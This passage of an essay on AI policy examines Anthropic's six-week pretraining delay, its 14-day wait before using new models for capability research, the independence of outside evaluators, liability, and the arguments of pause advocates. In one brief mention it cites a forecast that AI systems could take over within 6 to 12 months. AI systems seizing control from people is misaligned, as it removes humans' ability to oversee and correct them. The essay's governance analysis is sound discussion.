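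He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would certainly be substantial in the invented example if the leader stopped all progress, because the follower would gain 18 points and narrow the gap to 2.

But Anthropic delayed only one training run while its other research went on. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates this effect slightly. A leader gaining 10 points a month would lose less than one point in 2 to 3 days.

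This estimate measures how much time the delay adds for safety, not how much Anthropic sacrifices. A company could lose a good deal of money by selling its next model six weeks late and still postpone the danger by only a few days. The delay may therefore be sincere and costly but do almost nothing to slow AI down.

It is also hard to tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter replied that if the company was using the announcement as cover, somebody there would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but employees would have less to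 expose if a real safety decision happened to come at a convenient time.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. If investors had expected the company to lose its lead, the price should have fallen. They may have thought the delay trivial, liked the company's caution, or expected new laws to favor Anthropic, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so the announcement could not reduce what it had already raised from selling shares.

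Anthropic's second commitment may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this commitment as progress accelerated would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they could all be wrong in the same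 direction and support each other less than they seem to.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record mixed, with the company accepting short-term losses to do the right thing in some cases but not in others.

### What kind of law Anthropic wants

Anthropic's position on state laws and lawsuits is better evidence against the bootlegger reading than the six-week delay. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want a national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits as long as it complies. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability.

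Sacks and Amodei therefore agree that people should be able to sue AI companies but disagree about whether that is enough. Lawsuits work well when a company can pay for the harm it causes. They work badly when the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the company's value, and not at all if nobody survives to sue. But someone who thinks such catastrophes are very unlikely can reasonably prefer liability, because it doesn't give officials the power to decide which companies may compete. Constantin notes that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that take effect on 9 December.

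Karpf compares the outside evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's employees and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. If the evaluators earn as much as the employees, the money will probably come from Anthropic investors. Karpf also cites a critic who thinks that METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

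Anthropic has since given METR staff access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, under the terms in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). These terms give the evaluators more independence than Karpf feared, but they don't settle who pays the evaluators or give them the power to stop anything.

Karpf's larger objection was that bank supervisors have power only because the law places them in banks. Amodei partly accepts this in his November essay. He calls for a law that would require evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic would still have a head start in complying, which is what a bootlegger would want. But it would also give a veto over its main product to a government whose president has just called people who want to slow AI "a negative force".

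### What pause advocates say

People who want AI development to stop think the companies are asking for far too little, and they don't generally defend the companies against the charge of self-interest. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

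Häggström assumes that self-improving AI will need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level, an assumption he considers optimistic. Even so, six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of only 84 days, or less if researchers kept working with older models.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, Amodei's plan to buy time with a series of short waits could hardly begin before it was too late.

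The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown wouldn't be enough. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. They therefore share some of Trump's concern about China, but see a pause as a way to start negotiations.

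Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". This counts against the view that leading companies are calling for a pause to freeze the race. In the invented example, a complete freeze preserves the leader's advantage for as long as it lasts. Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning, but Anthropic opposes a freeze, and most of the people calling for one have no AI business to protect.

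A selfish market leader might still reject a freeze, because its investors are paying for growth and not just for first place, so Anthropic's opposition doesn't prove good faith. But it does mean the bootleggers and the Baptists want different rules here, whereas in Yandle's account both wanted the same one. Campaigners for a pause would gain little from a law that required audits and a 60-day wait but let training continue. Andreessen's warning applies best if they accept such a law as a victory and stop campaigning.

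### Who pays for a delay

Delaying AI could also delay its benefits, and the poorest people might lose most. A cheap system that gives reliable medical advice helps someone in a village without a doctor much more than a rich patient who can already see a good specialist, and the same is true of teaching or legal help. The people who would gain most also had no say in how fast American companies should develop AI. To them, a pause could look like comfortable people protecting themselves from a risk while others wait for medical care.

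Amodei has some sympathy for this argument. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten. Delaying it by a year would then cost 6 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's pause would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

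6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

Someone who shares the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% should think a year's pause worthwhile even if it removed only a hundredth of the danger. But someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 should oppose the pause, because even removing all of the danger would not save enough lives to justify the delay. The calculation also assumes that a pause makes AI safer. If a pause mainly let a less careful company or country take the lead, people would lose the medicine and also face a greater risk.

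Counting lives this way leaves out who is harmed. A patient who dies during the pause does not benefit from the reduced risk to everyone else. Pause advocates can reply that extinction would kill the poor too, and that poor people are no more likely to have agreed to risk extinction than to a pause. Both replies are fair, and together they support giving people outside the United States and China more say in whether to pause.

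People could also keep using existing models during a pause, and many of the poorest have barely begun to benefit from them. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only research on making future AI more capable, so a hospital could in principle use a new model while AI researchers were still waiting to use it for that research. A longer pause could make the same distinction. It would still delay any cure that only a stronger model could find, and nobody knows how many such cures there are.
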